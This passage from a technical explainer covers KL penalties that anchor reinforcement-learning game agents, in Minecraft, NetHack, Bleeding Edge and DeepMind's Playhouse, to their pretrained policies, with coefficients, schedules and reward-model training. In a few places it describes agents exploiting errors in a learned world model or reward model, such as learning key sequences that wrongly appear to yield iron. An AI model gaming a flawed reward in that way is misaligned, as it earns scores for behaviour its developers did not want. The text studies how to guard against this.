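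The algorithm that Dreamer 4 adapts used the KL in the opposite order. Hafner and colleagues reversed it to keep the policy within the range of reasonable behaviour, and they give no further reason. Another reason may be that the policy trains inside a world model learned from human play, whose predictions are likely to be least reliable after actions that people rarely take. If the world model wrongly predicts that some odd sequence of key presses produces iron, the policy can learn that sequence, and no experience of the real game will correct the mistake. The reverse KL is well suited to preventing this because it is the stricter of the two directions on actions that people rarely take.

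The world model makes mistakes. Its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and the items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. The team trained the policy and reward model on extra examples of successful play, but kept those examples out of the world model's training so that it would not make the agent's tasks look too easy.

Other parts of the design also reduce the risk of forgetting. Each simulated sequence starts from a moment in the recordings, and half of the recorded sequences show a player completing one of the tasks. The agent can therefore practise using a furnace from the start of training, before it has learned to get one. The penalty also applies in these later situations, which an agent starting each game with nothing would seldom reach. The team also froze the main network and trained only the small output networks for the policy and value function.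 Training the whole network gave slightly better results, but it took more computation and required the team to keep applying the earlier training losses to preserve what the network had learned.

### Dreamer 4's results

The team tested the agents in the real game across 1,000 games of 60 minutes each. The table shows the percentage of games in which each agent obtained an item.

| Item | OpenAI's early-game model | Dreamer 4 before reinforcement learning | Dreamer 4 |
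|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 84.3 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Reinforcement learning hardly changed the success rates for early items and raised those for later ones. Plain reinforcement learning had done the opposite in the competition entry by Scheller and colleagues. It is unclear how much of the difference is due to the KL penalty, because Hafner and colleagues report no run without it, and starting from recorded situations or freezing the main network could also have protected the later skills.

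The comparison with OpenAI's agent also needs care, because the early-game model in the table had no reinforcement learning. The version trained with reinforcement learning, which practised in the real game, found diamonds in almost 20% of its ten-minute games. Dreamer 4 also received a list of tasks to complete in order, from mining logs to mining diamonds, while OpenAI's model received no instructions. Before reinforcement learning, Dreamer 4's policy made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of games with the list of tasks, but a version trained without tasks did so in only 0.1%.

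Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 used 100 times less data than OpenAI's policy. They count all 270,000 hours of web video that OpenAI's team found, but the team trained the policy on only about 70,000 of those hours, so the ratio is closer to 28.

### Diamonds without human data

An earlier agent in the same series, DreamerV3, found diamonds without learning from any human play. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained it from scratch for about 1,400 hours in the real game, where it learned its world model as it played. It had an entropy bonus but no cloned policy to stay close to. All ten agents they trained found at least one diamond during training, and by the end they found diamonds in 0.4% of games.

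Human play is therefore not essential for finding diamonds, but DreamerV3 had much easier controls. It could craft an item with a single action, without opening a menu and dragging materials into place. It also received exact counts of the items it was carrying, while Dreamer 4 had to read them from the screen. The DreamerV3 team chose a setting that let it break blocks without holding down the attack key for a long time, because it would be hard for a policy that samples its actions to keep a key pressed. Baker and colleagues had based their argument for starting from human play on the same difficulty.

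Results for simpler algorithms suggest that these changes matter a lot. PPO trained from scratch with the easier controls earned an average reward of 5.1, where each of the 12 items on the way to a diamond was worth 1 point. OpenAI's agent, trained from random weights with a mouse and keyboard, never learned to collect logs reliably. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including rewards and game length, but DreamerV3 is still weak evidence that an agent using a mouse and keyboard could do without a cloned policy.

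### The direction of the penalty in recent agents

Published game agents differ in the direction of their KL penalty, and the more recent ones tend to use the reverse KL.

| Agent | Reference policy | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | cloned policy | not stated in the article |
| TStarBot-X (2020) | cloned policy, with specialised versions for some exploiters | not stated |
| OpenAI's Minecraft agent (2022) | cloned policy | forward |
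| Dreamer 4 (2025) | cloned policy | reverse |
| Minecraft agent trained on 100,000 generated tasks (2025) | pretrained policy | reverse |
| Faynt, for Super Smash Bros. Melee (2026) | cloned policy after further imitation | reverse, with both directions in a later run |

This does not show that the reverse KL works better than the forward KL. The Dreamer 4 paper reports no run with the forward KL, and the Faynt runs do not isolate the effect of the KL's direction.

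Continuing to train on the original data can also preserve earlier abilities. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes this approach for an agent that plays many 3D games and is built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. When the team trained the agent to imitate people's play, they mixed in some of Gemini's original training data and found this crucial for preserving abilities such as conversation and reasoning. Like replay cloning, this method rehearses old skills in the situations where the model first learned them. But it protects skills from Gemini's original training, while the KL penalties in the table protect what an agent learned in pretraining, before reinforcement learning.

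## How strongly to anchor

The coefficient sets how much more reward an agent must gain to justify moving away from the pretrained policy. If the coefficient is too high, the agent keeps playing like the people in the recordings and learns little from the reward. If it is too low, fine-tuning erases latent skills almost as much as it would with no penalty. Baker and colleagues saw both failures in Minecraft, but they do not list the coefficients that caused them.

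### Too strong and too weak

Suppose a Minecraft agent faces two situations. In the first, a useful action that the play policy takes only 1% of the time is worth 1 point more than the alternative. In the second, the play policy splits its choices evenly between two actions, one of which begins a latent skill. The agent hasn't yet discovered what that skill can earn, so it rates the action 1 point worse than the other. Under the forward KL, the coefficient determines how often the tuned policy ends up taking each action:

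| Coefficient | Useful new action (play policy: 1%) | First step of the latent skill (play policy: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 9% |
| 2 | 2% | 38% |
| 20 | 1% | 49% |

With a coefficient of 0.02, the agent adopts the new action almost completely but loses nearly all of the skill. With a coefficient of 2, it keeps the skill but hardly learns anything. The penalty applies equally to a useless habit and an undiscovered skill, so no single coefficient works well for both learning the new action and keeping the skill. A coefficient near 0.2 is a tolerable compromise here only because both gaps in value happen to be 1 point.

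A student project tried to fine-tune OpenAI's early-game Minecraft model to make an iron sword, rewarding it for different materials in each of five training phases. The students varied the KL coefficient, the learning rate and another setting over several orders of magnitude, but the agent either kept its old behaviour or deteriorated into random wandering, with nothing useful in between.

This is weak evidence about the penalty. Each phase apparently lasted only 10,000 steps in each of ten copies of the game, or about eight minutes of play per copy, whereas OpenAI's agent trained for the equivalent of nearly 27 years. An agent that never reaches a reward has nothing to learn from, whatever the coefficient. The rewards may also have been poorly chosen. The agent lost 0.1 points at every step and 50 points for dying, so if death ended the game, the agent lost no more points by dying than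 by surviving another 25 seconds without making progress.

### Why only the ratio matters

If a developer multiplies every reward and the KL coefficient by ten, the whole objective becomes ten times as large and the best policy stays the same. A coefficient of 0.2 in a game where an iron pickaxe earns 4 points is therefore as strong as a coefficient of 2 where it earns 40. The students had made their rewards large to override the model's existing behaviour, which has the same effect as lowering the coefficient.

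OpenAI's preliminary and main Minecraft runs used different rewards as well as different KL coefficients, so their penalties have to be compared relative to the reward. In the preliminary runs, Baker and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.4, twice the value in the later main runs. They also gave every type of item the same total reward of 1 point, while the main runs gave 4 points for an iron pickaxe and 8 for a diamond pickaxe. Relative to the reward, the preliminary penalty was twice as strong for logs, eight times as strong for an iron pickaxe and 16 times as strong for a diamond pickaxe.

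Software that rescales rewards or advantages changes the ratio too, often without the developer noticing. Many versions of PPO divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the rewards by ten then has no effect, but the strength of the penalty depends on how much the agent's results vary. If the standard deviation falls to 0.05, every advantage becomes 20 times as large, which has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient by 20. An agent that is stuck, and whose results differ mainly by chance, could therefore lose most of the penalty's protection.

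*Auto MC-Reward*, which uses a language model to write reward functions for Minecraft tasks, uses a KL coefficient of 0.125 and rescales the rewards instead. It keeps a running average of the size of the agent's total reward per game and, if this is above 1, divides each reward by it, so the KL penalty becomes relatively stronger as the agent improves. When the average reaches 10, a reward of 1 counts as 0.1, and the coefficient has the same effect as 1.25 would with the original rewards.

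That system also gives an entropy bonus a weight of 0.1, so the pull towards random play is nearly as strong as the pull towards the reference policy. Where all actions seem equally good, the agent will settle somewhere between the two. (Its reference policy is not strictly a play policy, because the final round of cloning used recordings of another program, GITM, and not of people.)

For robots, the strength of the penalty also depends on how much randomness the policy has. Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues (2025), in *ExT*, fine-tuned a policy that controls an excavator by choosing speeds for its joints. The network outputs a mean speed, and during training the system adds random variation around it. If two such policies have means μ and μ₀ and the same standard deviation σ, the KL divergence between them is

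(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ²)

If both policies are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ, a difference of 0.1 between their mean actions gives a KL divergence of 0.5 nats when σ is 0.1 and 2 nats when σ is 0.05. Halving σ therefore quadruples the penalty for the same change in behaviour, even if the coefficient stays the same.

### The Minecraft schedule

In the main Minecraft runs, Baker and colleagues started with a fairly high coefficient and reduced it throughout training. It began at 0.2, and they multiplied it by 0.9995 after each iteration, one full round of play and training. After k iterations it was

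ρ = 0.2 × 0.9995ᵏ

This halves about every 1,386 iterations (ln 2 / (−ln 0.9995)). The runs lasted about 4,000 iterations and 1.4 million games, or about 350 games per iteration. The last column of the table shows the probability an action keeps under the forward KL if the play policy takes it half the time and the agent rates it 1 point worse than the alternative.

| Iteration | Games played | Coefficient | Probability left |
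|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 9.0% |
| 286 | 100,000 | 0.173 | 7.9% |
| 1,386 | 485,000 | 0.100 | 4.8% |
| 2,772 | 970,000 | 0.050 | 2.4% |
| 4,000 | 1.4 million | 0.027 | 1.3% |

After 100,000 games, the point at which the unprotected agent stopped improving, the penalty had lost only 13% of its strength.

Baker and colleagues say that decaying the KL coefficient ensures the policy "can eventually maximize the reward function", however far it has to move from the pretrained policy. This is true of the objective in the long run, because the penalty vanishes as its coefficient approaches zero. But their runs ended with the coefficient at 0.027, or 14% of its starting value. At the same rate, reaching 0.001 would have taken about 10,600 iterations, or 16 days of training instead of six. The agent that made diamond pickaxes was still anchored, though more weakly than at the start, and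 we can't tell from the experiment whether removing the anchor by the end would have helped or hurt. Even with a coefficient of zero, the agent could fail to discover the best policy.

The penalty also decays with the iteration count, regardless of what the agent has learned. It is weakest when the agent needs the last skills, such as mining diamonds. An agent that learned the early steps more slowly would reach the furnace with an even weaker penalty protecting its pretrained skills. The decay was slow enough for the agent to smelt iron in these runs, but a run with less computing power or a longer chain of items might need a slower one.

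### Coefficients in other agents

Wołczyk and colleagues also decayed the kickstarting coefficient in NetHack, multiplying it by 0.99998 after every training step. OpenAI used a lower factor in Minecraft, 0.9995, but applied it once per iteration, which covers far more frames than a training step. If each NetHack step used one batch of 128 sequences of 32 frames, as the paper's settings suggest, the coefficient halved about every 140 million frames, compared with about every 5.8 billion in Minecraft.

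| Agent | Coefficient | Change during training | Reward on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Minecraft agent | 0.2 | halves every 1,386 iterations | 1 to 8 points per type of item |
| The same, preliminary runs | 0.4 | presumably the same | 1 point per type of item |
| *Auto MC-Reward* | 0.125 | none stated | about 1 for success, less once returns are high |
| NetHack agent, kickstarting | 0.5 | halves every 35,000 training steps | gains in the game's score |
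| NetHack agent, replay cloning | 2 | constant | gains in the game's score |
| Dreamer 4 in Minecraft | 0.3 | none stated | only the sign of the advantage |
| Excavator | 0.02 | none stated | reward for digging |

The values in this column vary a hundredfold, but they are a poor guide to which agents stayed closest to their reference policies. The rewards are on different scales, Dreamer 4 and the excavator use the reverse KL where the others use the forward KL, and replay cloning applies the penalty to stored states. Settings do not carry over well even within one paper. For EWC, which penalizes changes to the network's weights, Wołczyk and colleagues used a coefficient of 100 with the robot arm and two million in NetHack.

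### Fixed, adaptive and hard limits

A fixed coefficient is the simplest choice, and it protects late skills as strongly as early ones. Its drawback is a permanent bias towards the play policy. With the reverse KL in the reward, there is a simple limit on what this bias can cost. The tuned policy maximises reward minus penalty, so it must do at least as well on that measure as the policy that earns the most reward. The reward it gives up therefore can't exceed the coefficient times the total divergence of that best policy from the reference. If the best policy diverges by 0.1 nats per frame in a 12,000-frame Minecraft game, a coefficient of 0.02 could cost up to

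0.02 × 0.1 × 12,000 = 24 points

That equals the combined worth of all the items up to and including the iron pickaxe. The true loss may be far smaller, but a coefficient that looks negligible for one frame can matter over a long game.

An adaptive coefficient changes during training to keep divergence near a chosen target. When Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO, they tested a rule that halved the coefficient after each round if divergence was below two-thirds of the target and doubled it if divergence was more than one and a half times the target. On their seven simulated robot tasks, the best adaptive setting scored 0.74, the best fixed coefficient 0.72, and clipping 0.82. But they measured divergence from the previous round's policy, so these scores don't show how well the rule would work with a frozen play policy.

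The rule is attractive for game agents because it removes the dependence on reward scale. If the rewards double and the agent starts to drift faster, the coefficient rises until the drift is back on target. But the developer now has to choose the target, which is no easier than choosing the coefficient. An agent that is learning something useful, such as how to fight underground, needs to diverge more than before, and the rule will respond by strengthening the penalty. An average can also hide a large local change. An agent can meet a target of 0.1 nats per frame by matching the pretrained policy exactly in 95% of frames and diverging by 2 nats in the rest, which may be the frames where it needs a latent skill.

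With a hard limit, the training algorithm maximises reward only among policies whose divergence stays below a set amount. A large enough reward can outweigh any penalty, but it cannot override a limit. If the play policy takes an action half the time and the forward KL in that frame may not exceed 0.1 nats, the tuned policy must still take the action at least 29% of the time, however low the agent estimates its value to be. This would protect a latent skill well in the frames where the limit applied. It would also protect bad habits equally well and prevent the agent from ever mastering a task that requires a larger change. A limit on the average over many frames would not guarantee this protection in any single frame.

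### Moving the reference between phases

Developers who train an agent in phases can also replace the reference policy after each one. The student project did this, penalising divergence from the previous phase's final policy. Updating the reference protects skills that the agent learned in earlier phases of fine-tuning and that the original play policy never had. It also lets the agent move far from the original policy over several phases while staying close to its current reference.

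Small losses can add up when the reference policy moves. Suppose an action of a latent skill starts at 50% probability and each of five phases halves it, leaving 1.6%. The final forward KL from the original play policy is 1.39 nats, which is a large penalty. If the reference is instead reset to the current policy at the start of each phase, the KL is 0.14 nats for the first halving and only 0.006 for the fifth. The penalty weakens as the skill disappears because the reference itself takes the action less often.

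Using two penalties, one toward the frozen play policy and one toward the policy from the latest phase, would avoid this, but the developer would have two coefficients to choose. One training run of the Super Smash Bros. agent Faynt combined penalties in a similar way, although its second reference was the policy that had collected the latest batch.

### How much reward the penalty costs

In the excavator experiment, Zhai and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off. They used behavior cloning to train a policy on three tasks: digging, dumping soil and moving the arm to a target. The demonstrations came from a reward-trained agent and scripted controllers rather than human play. They then fine-tuned the policy with PPO on digging alone, under three new conditions: a stair-shaped limit on digging depth, unfamiliar soil and a smaller shovel. The penalty was a reverse KL with a coefficient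 of 0.02.

In all three cases, the policy largely kept its accuracy at moving the arm when trained with the penalty, but became much less accurate without it. The penalty had little effect on success at digging under the new conditions, with differences of −0.6%, −0.4% and +1.3% relative to training without it.

This result is surprising because the agent never performed the arm-moving task during fine-tuning. A penalty applied on digging states preserved a skill used in other states, whereas kickstarting in NetHack did little for performance on Sokoban puzzles, which the agent seldom reached. A likely reason is that keeping the digging behaviour similar also limited how far the shared weights moved. It helped that training lasted only 100 rounds at a very low learning rate, and that digging in new soil calls for adjustments to a skill the policy already had. An agent that has to learn a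 quite different behaviour would give up more reward or lose more of its existing skills. Zhai and colleagues also report results for only one nonzero coefficient, so the experiment shows that this value works well but not how the results change with the strength of the penalty.

In the board game Diplomacy, a weak anchor improved both performance and resemblance to people. Seven players write their moves in secret and carry them out at the same time, so a good move depends on what the others are likely to do. The program in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* chooses moves by searching ahead, penalizing reverse KL from a policy cloned from human games. The penalty applies during the search, with no fine-tuning of a network. With a coefficient of 0.001, the program scored about 5% better than the same kind of search without a penalty and was about 6% better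 at predicting the moves people made. The paper compares this with two earlier programs that predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of human moves.

The strength of a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 again depends on the scale of the values. Under the reverse KL, an advantage of 0.005 in value multiplies the odds of choosing one move over another by exp(5) ≈ 148, relative to the human policy. An advantage of 0.0005 multiplies them by only 1.6. The program therefore follows its search when one move is clearly better and the human policy when the moves are nearly equal. Choosing the human move then loses little value, and it may help, since small differences in estimated value are often errors. With the penalty, the search also models the other players' behaviour more realistically.

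*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) points out that a large coefficient keeps the program close to the cloned policy. That would limit its strength, because cloned policies in chess, Go and Diplomacy play worse than the people they imitate. Performance in Diplomacy thus rises with a little anchoring and falls with a lot. The same pattern may not hold in Minecraft, where the agent plays alone and gains nothing from behaving as other players expect.

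Driving is closer to Diplomacy, because resembling people is part of the goal. A simulated driver that trains only with copies of itself can learn conventions that no human driver follows, and then do badly among people. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (Cornelisse and Vinitsky, 2024) uses human data to regularise this kind of training. In such tasks, a developer may reasonably accept a stronger anchor than the reward alone would justify.

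### Choosing a value

The first step is to find out how large the advantages are, after any rescaling and with distant rewards discounted. A period of training only the value function, before the policy starts to change, provides these numbers. The developer can then decide how much better a rare action has to be before the agent should adopt it. Under the forward KL, an action that the play policy almost never takes reaches a probability of one half when it is worth about twice the coefficient more than the alternatives. This gives a simple starting point:

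coefficient ≈ ½ × the smallest advantage that should change the agent's habits

In the Minecraft runs, that advantage was 0.4 points at the start, about the value of three logs, and 0.05 at the end, the value of a single plank. An iron pickaxe earns 4 points, but discounting reduces that to 0.03 when the pickaxe is 5,000 steps away, so even the final penalty could outweigh it. Under the reverse KL, the coefficient must be even smaller for the agent to adopt very rare actions.

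The estimate is rough, so the next step is to try values on either side of it, spaced by a factor of three or more. The runs need to be long enough for the agent to begin earning new rewards. The learning rate needs adjusting along with the penalty. Baker and colleagues found that their agent needed a much lower rate without the penalty, so comparing values at a single learning rate can make a weak anchor look worse than it is.

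Total reward is not enough to judge these runs, because it can rise while the agent is losing skills it will need later. Three further measurements help to separate the possible problems:

| Measurement | Penalty too strong | Penalty too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the frozen play policy | stays near zero | rises quickly and keeps rising |
| Reward for each item | hardly changes | early items improve, later ones never appear |
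| Success when started from saved games | stays at the play policy's level | falls for skills not yet in use |

The saved games are the most informative of these because they test a skill directly, as they did in NetHack. The developer should run these tests on the play policy first, because no KL coefficient can preserve a skill that the policy lacks at the start, and such a skill needs more demonstrations. It is best to record the divergence both on average and for the few per cent of frames where it is highest.

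If the reward stays flat at every coefficient while the divergence responds normally, the agent is probably not finding any reward, and the developer should look at the reward function or the starting situations instead. If the agent still passes the saved-game tests but the reward has stopped rising, the developer can reasonably lower the coefficient, keep testing, and go back to an earlier copy of the agent if a skill starts to fail. The decay then depends on what the agent can do, rather than on the number of iterations as in OpenAI's schedule.

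## Fine-tuning on human preferences

The item rewards in Minecraft stay accurate however much fine-tuning changes the policy, because an iron ingot counts the same however the agent obtained it. Nobody can write a similar rule for building a house in the style of a village, so developers train a reward model on human judgments instead. The reward model is likely to be wrong about behaviour unlike anything people judged, so an agent that drifts far from its starting policy can receive high scores for behaviour people would dislike. The agent can also lose skills as it drifts.

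Most reward models learn from comparisons between two recordings, A and B. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers A with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points means 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so the scale is arbitrary. If the judgments never contradict each other, training can keep stretching the scores apart. A KL coefficient then has no fixed meaning until someone fixes the scale.

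People can only judge behaviour that some policy has produced. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) points out that a reward model is therefore useful only "in the neighbourhood of the current policy", and that developers have to collect more judgments as training goes on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this limit as a statistical reason for the KL penalty in language-model training, since the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained.

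### Choosing a jump pad in Bleeding Edge

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied the whole training sequence used for language-model assistants to an agent that plays Bleeding Edge, an online game for two teams of four. On the map they used, players start at one of four points on a small island and run to one of three jump pads, each of which throws them onto a different part of the main island. A good run takes about ten seconds. They wanted the agent to always use one chosen pad.

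The team trained a policy by behavioural cloning on 9,875 hours of recorded play from 8,788 matches. Its network has 103 million weights, takes roughly the last three seconds of the game as input and controls the buttons and sticks of a gamepad. The policy reached a pad in 56% of 1,000 test runs, most often the middle one, as human players do. An agent pressing random buttons never reached a pad.

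Next, the team fine-tuned the pretrained agent by cloning 300 successful runs, 100 for each pad, all with the character the agent would use. The fine-tuned agent reached a pad in 89% of runs and spread its choices more evenly. A network trained only on these 300 runs failed in around 20% of cases, about twice as often. If it missed a pad, it kept running into the wall behind. The fine-tuned agent could turn round and try again, although none of the 300 recordings showed a miss. It had apparently learned this from the broader set of recordings used in pretraining and kept it through the second round of cloning.

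To train the reward model, Jelley and colleagues recorded 2,400 runs by the curated policy and set aside 1,400 for testing. They ranked the runs with a rule in place of human judgments. Runs that reached the chosen pad ranked highest, followed by runs that reached another pad and then runs that reached none, with faster runs ranked higher within each group. Comparing every pair of the 1,000 training runs gives about 500,000 comparisons, but 100 were enough for over 90% accuracy when the reward model used the curated policy's internal representation of the game. The team estimates that a person could make 100 comparisons in under an hour. They also limited the growth of the reward model's scores during training and then rescaled them to between 0 and 1.

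The last stage used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. It has no value function, and it multiplies the gradient of every action in a run by the score for the whole run:

r(run) · Σ ∇ ln π(a | h)

Training took 9,600 runs, or about a day of play, in batches of 16. The agent learned to reach the left-hand pad consistently when that was the goal. Reward models trained on more comparisons generally gave better results.

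This was an easy test of the reward model because the artificial judge was always consistent and its rule described exactly what the team wanted. Human judges disagree and overlook things, which leaves more errors for an agent to exploit.

### Last-layer tuning as a substitute for the penalty

Jelley and colleagues tried adding a KL penalty toward the curated policy and found it unnecessary. They suggest that this was because reinforcement learning updated only the small block that turns the main network's output into gamepad actions. The dimensions they give imply that this block holds about 1% of the weights.

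With the rest frozen, the main network still converts what the agent sees into the same internal features, so fine-tuning cannot damage the agent's ability to recognise a jump pad or an opponent. It can only change how the agent responds to them. If the agent loses a skill, the features that skill relied on are still there, which should make it easier to relearn.

However, the agent uses the output block in every situation, so training that block on one task can change the agent's actions in others. The AppleRetrieval agent had only two trainable parameters and still forgot how to walk back. Jelley and colleagues' play policy had learned from recordings of whole matches, but they measured only whether the tuned agent reached the right pad, not whether it could still fight after landing on the main island. Their experiment therefore shows that the agent did not need the penalty for a ten-second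 task, but it does not show whether last-layer tuning protects latent skills.

Evidence from other agents with mostly frozen networks is mixed. *Beyond Imitation* found that a robot navigated better without the penalty, while Nottingham and colleagues found the penalty important in Minecraft even though they trained only small add-on layers. Dreamer 4 combined a frozen main network with a KL penalty. Last-layer tuning is most likely to be enough on its own when the task is short and the agent already succeeds fairly often. The curated policy reached the left-hand pad in over 30% of runs, so REINFORCE had many successes to learn from.

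### The right-hand pad and the choice of reference policy

The same training raised success on the right-hand pad to only about 40%, although that pad looked equally easy. Jelley and colleagues found that this was because only 1% of the curated policy's runs that reached the right-hand pad had started from the two right-hand starting points, where half of all runs start.

If the curated policy reached this pad in about 30% of all runs, it reached it in only about 0.6% of the runs that started on the right. About 4,800 of the 9,600 training runs would have started there. At the original 0.6% rate, fewer than 30 of them would have reached the pad and earned the full reward. An agent that always succeeded from the left and never from the right would score 50%, so one would expect a result near 40% if the agent learned mostly from runs that started on the left.

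The narrow policy also produced misleading data for the reward model. A simpler reward model that did not use the agent's internal representation became less accurate for the right-hand pad with more comparisons and ended at about 20%, far worse than guessing. Of the successful right-hand runs, 84% began from the same starting point, and the team suspects that the model learned to reward short runs from that point instead of runs that reached the pad. The reward model that used the agent's representation did not have this problem.

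Starting reinforcement learning from the original play policy gave more even results for the two pads. But this policy began with a lower success rate, learned more slowly and finished with a lower success rate. The reward models may explain part of the shortfall, because the team had trained them on runs by the curated policy and then used them to score a policy that behaved differently.

The team solved the problem with what they call preference fine-tuning, an extra round of cloning before reinforcement learning. They trained the curated policy to imitate the highest-scoring 20% of the 1,000 training runs. With the same amount of reinforcement learning afterwards, the agent reached the right-hand pad in nearly every run. By the estimate above, only about three of the 1,000 runs went from a right-hand start to the right-hand pad, so the agent must have learned the general habit of going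 right mainly from runs that started on the left.

These results matter for choosing a reference policy, because a penalty toward a narrow policy makes its gaps expensive to fill. Suppose the right-hand pad earns 1 point more than any other outcome, and the system subtracts a reverse KL penalty from the reward, added up over the run. Raising the chance of reaching the pad from 0.6% to 90% costs at least

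0.9 ln(0.9/0.006) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.994) ≈ 4.3 nats

while raising it from 30% costs at least 0.8. The change is worthwhile only with a coefficient below about 0.21 in the first case, but below about 0.76 in the second. A developer who tuned the coefficient on the left-hand pad could choose a value that made the right-hand pad not worth learning.

The penalty's two purposes also require different reference policies. The best reference for keeping the agent where the reward model is reliable is the policy whose runs people judged, here the curated one. The reference for preserving latent skills should be the broad play policy, since curation may already have removed some of them. But the broad policy failed to reach any pad in 44% of runs, and a strong penalty toward it would preserve those failures too.

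A developer could start from the curated policy and use the play policy as the reference. A forward KL penalty would then push the agent back towards routes that curation had made rare. The developer could also use both policies as references, with a weak coefficient for the play policy and a stronger one for the curated policy. Jelley and colleagues tested neither option, so both are inferences from the right-hand pad result. At a minimum, the developer should check how often each candidate reference succeeds from every starting point, because the overall rate of 89% did not show a gap that affected half the runs.

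### Cloning alongside reinforcement learning

DeepMind's agents in the Playhouse, a simulated house full of furniture and toys, faced a much wider range of tasks. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and another, the solver, carries them out or answers. The team collected 2.94 years of play between pairs of people and cloned a solver from it. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reported that this agent succeeded in 75% of interactions with people who were not trying to make it fail. The team started with cloning because an agent that acts at random would need an enormous number of human judgments, and because people are more willing to keep working with one that already behaves sensibly.

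Two episodes in the Playhouse are hard to compare, because the rooms, objects and instructions all differ. The Interactive Agents Team therefore asked people to watch a single episode and mark the moments when the solver made progress or a mistake. They collected 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 episodes. The reward model gives each moment a utility, U. If all the marks between two moments are positive, training minimises

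−ln σ(U_later − U_earlier)

and if all are negative, it swaps the two utilities. The reward at each step is the change in utility, so the rewards for an episode add up to its final utility minus its initial one. An agent that picks up the right toy, drops it and picks it up again gains no more than one that picks it up once and holds on to it.

For reinforcement learning, the system recreated the rooms from a recorded episode and replayed the human setter's behaviour while the agent acted freely. Half of each training batch came from this new play, and the agent learned from the reward model on it. The other half came from recordings of two people, on which the agent continued behavioural cloning. This cloning serves much the same purpose as replay cloning, which preserved skills in NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge, but its target is what a person did rather than a frozen policy's probabilities.

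Continued cloning probably also helped keep the reward model reliable. Some of the marked episodes showed two people playing together, so an agent that stays close to human play stays close to behaviour the reward model has learned to score. The team also added variety to the reward model's training data by swapping in the wrong instruction or the wrong reply in about a third of the episodes and labelling the result a failure.

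They also added a KL penalty toward the cloned policy, with a weight of 0.001, but found that only the part of the policy that decides when to speak needed it. They do not explain why. The agent may have been able to gain reward by talking more often than people do, since raters marked each of the solver's remarks separately. For movement, continued cloning was apparently enough to keep the policy from drifting.

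In live tests, people judged the resulting agent successful in 89% of interactions, about 93% of the rate for human solvers (the paper gives 92% elsewhere). The agent trained only by cloning did significantly worse. A cloned agent more than twice the size also did significantly worse in tests on recorded scenarios. On a task of putting one object next to another, further cloning had stopped helping, but adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. The gains were larger for movement than for answering questions.

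People scored these agents directly, so exploiting the reward model's errors would not have raised their scores. The comparisons all measure what reinforcement learning adds to cloning, but none tests an agent with cloning switched off during reinforcement learning. The team also trained agents on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks, apparently with cloning still on. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions from people, which suggests that continued cloning does not guarantee broad ability.

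The team dealt with the reward model's limited range by collecting new judgments. They gathered about 55,000 episodes in which people asked the cloned agent to build a tower, trained a reward model on them and used it to improve the agent. They then repeated the process with 66,000 episodes from the improved agent. The agent got better each round, and after the second it scored higher than people at this task. New judgments let the reward model follow the policy as it changes, whereas a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the pretrained one. However, new judgments don't help with skills that the new episodes don't involve.

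The Interactive Agents Team also warns that people may judge only an action's immediate effect. If raters often mark an action as a mistake, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to reach a later goal. These faulty judgments would weaken latent skills that begin with an apparent step backwards.

### The MineRL BASALT contests

The MineRL BASALT contests in 2021 and 2022 tested learning from human feedback in Minecraft with far smaller budgets. The four tasks were to find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, build an animal pen in a village and build a house that matched the village. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing each task but no reward function, and human judges compared videos of the finished agents.

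In the 2021 MineRL BASALT competition, the team NotYourRL trained a reward model on comparisons it labelled automatically to save time. It always ranked clips of people above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above clips of random play, and later clips above earlier ones. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on every task, but that training on it did not visibly improve the agent. The team submitted the version trained only by imitation and came third. A reward model can tell a person from an agent by how smoothly the camera moves, for example, without learning anything about building a pen. High accuracy on its own comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will be useful in fine-tuning.

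By 2022, entrants could start from OpenAI's Minecraft play policy. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) describes prize-winning research entries from two teams that used preferences. KAIROS learned from demonstrations and human comparisons together, using a cloning loss and a penalty on the KL divergence between successive versions of the policy. Like PPO's clipping, this penalty does not anchor the agent to the play policy. KABasalt planned to train a reward model on preferences after an imitation phase, and spent much of its effort making the play policy work with existing reinforcement learning software.

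| 2022 entry | Average score |
|---|---|
| Expert human players | 2.17 and 2.43 |
| GoUp (winner): scripts, image recognition and a fine-tuned play policy | 0.73 |
| Play policy with further cloning, supplied by the organisers | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

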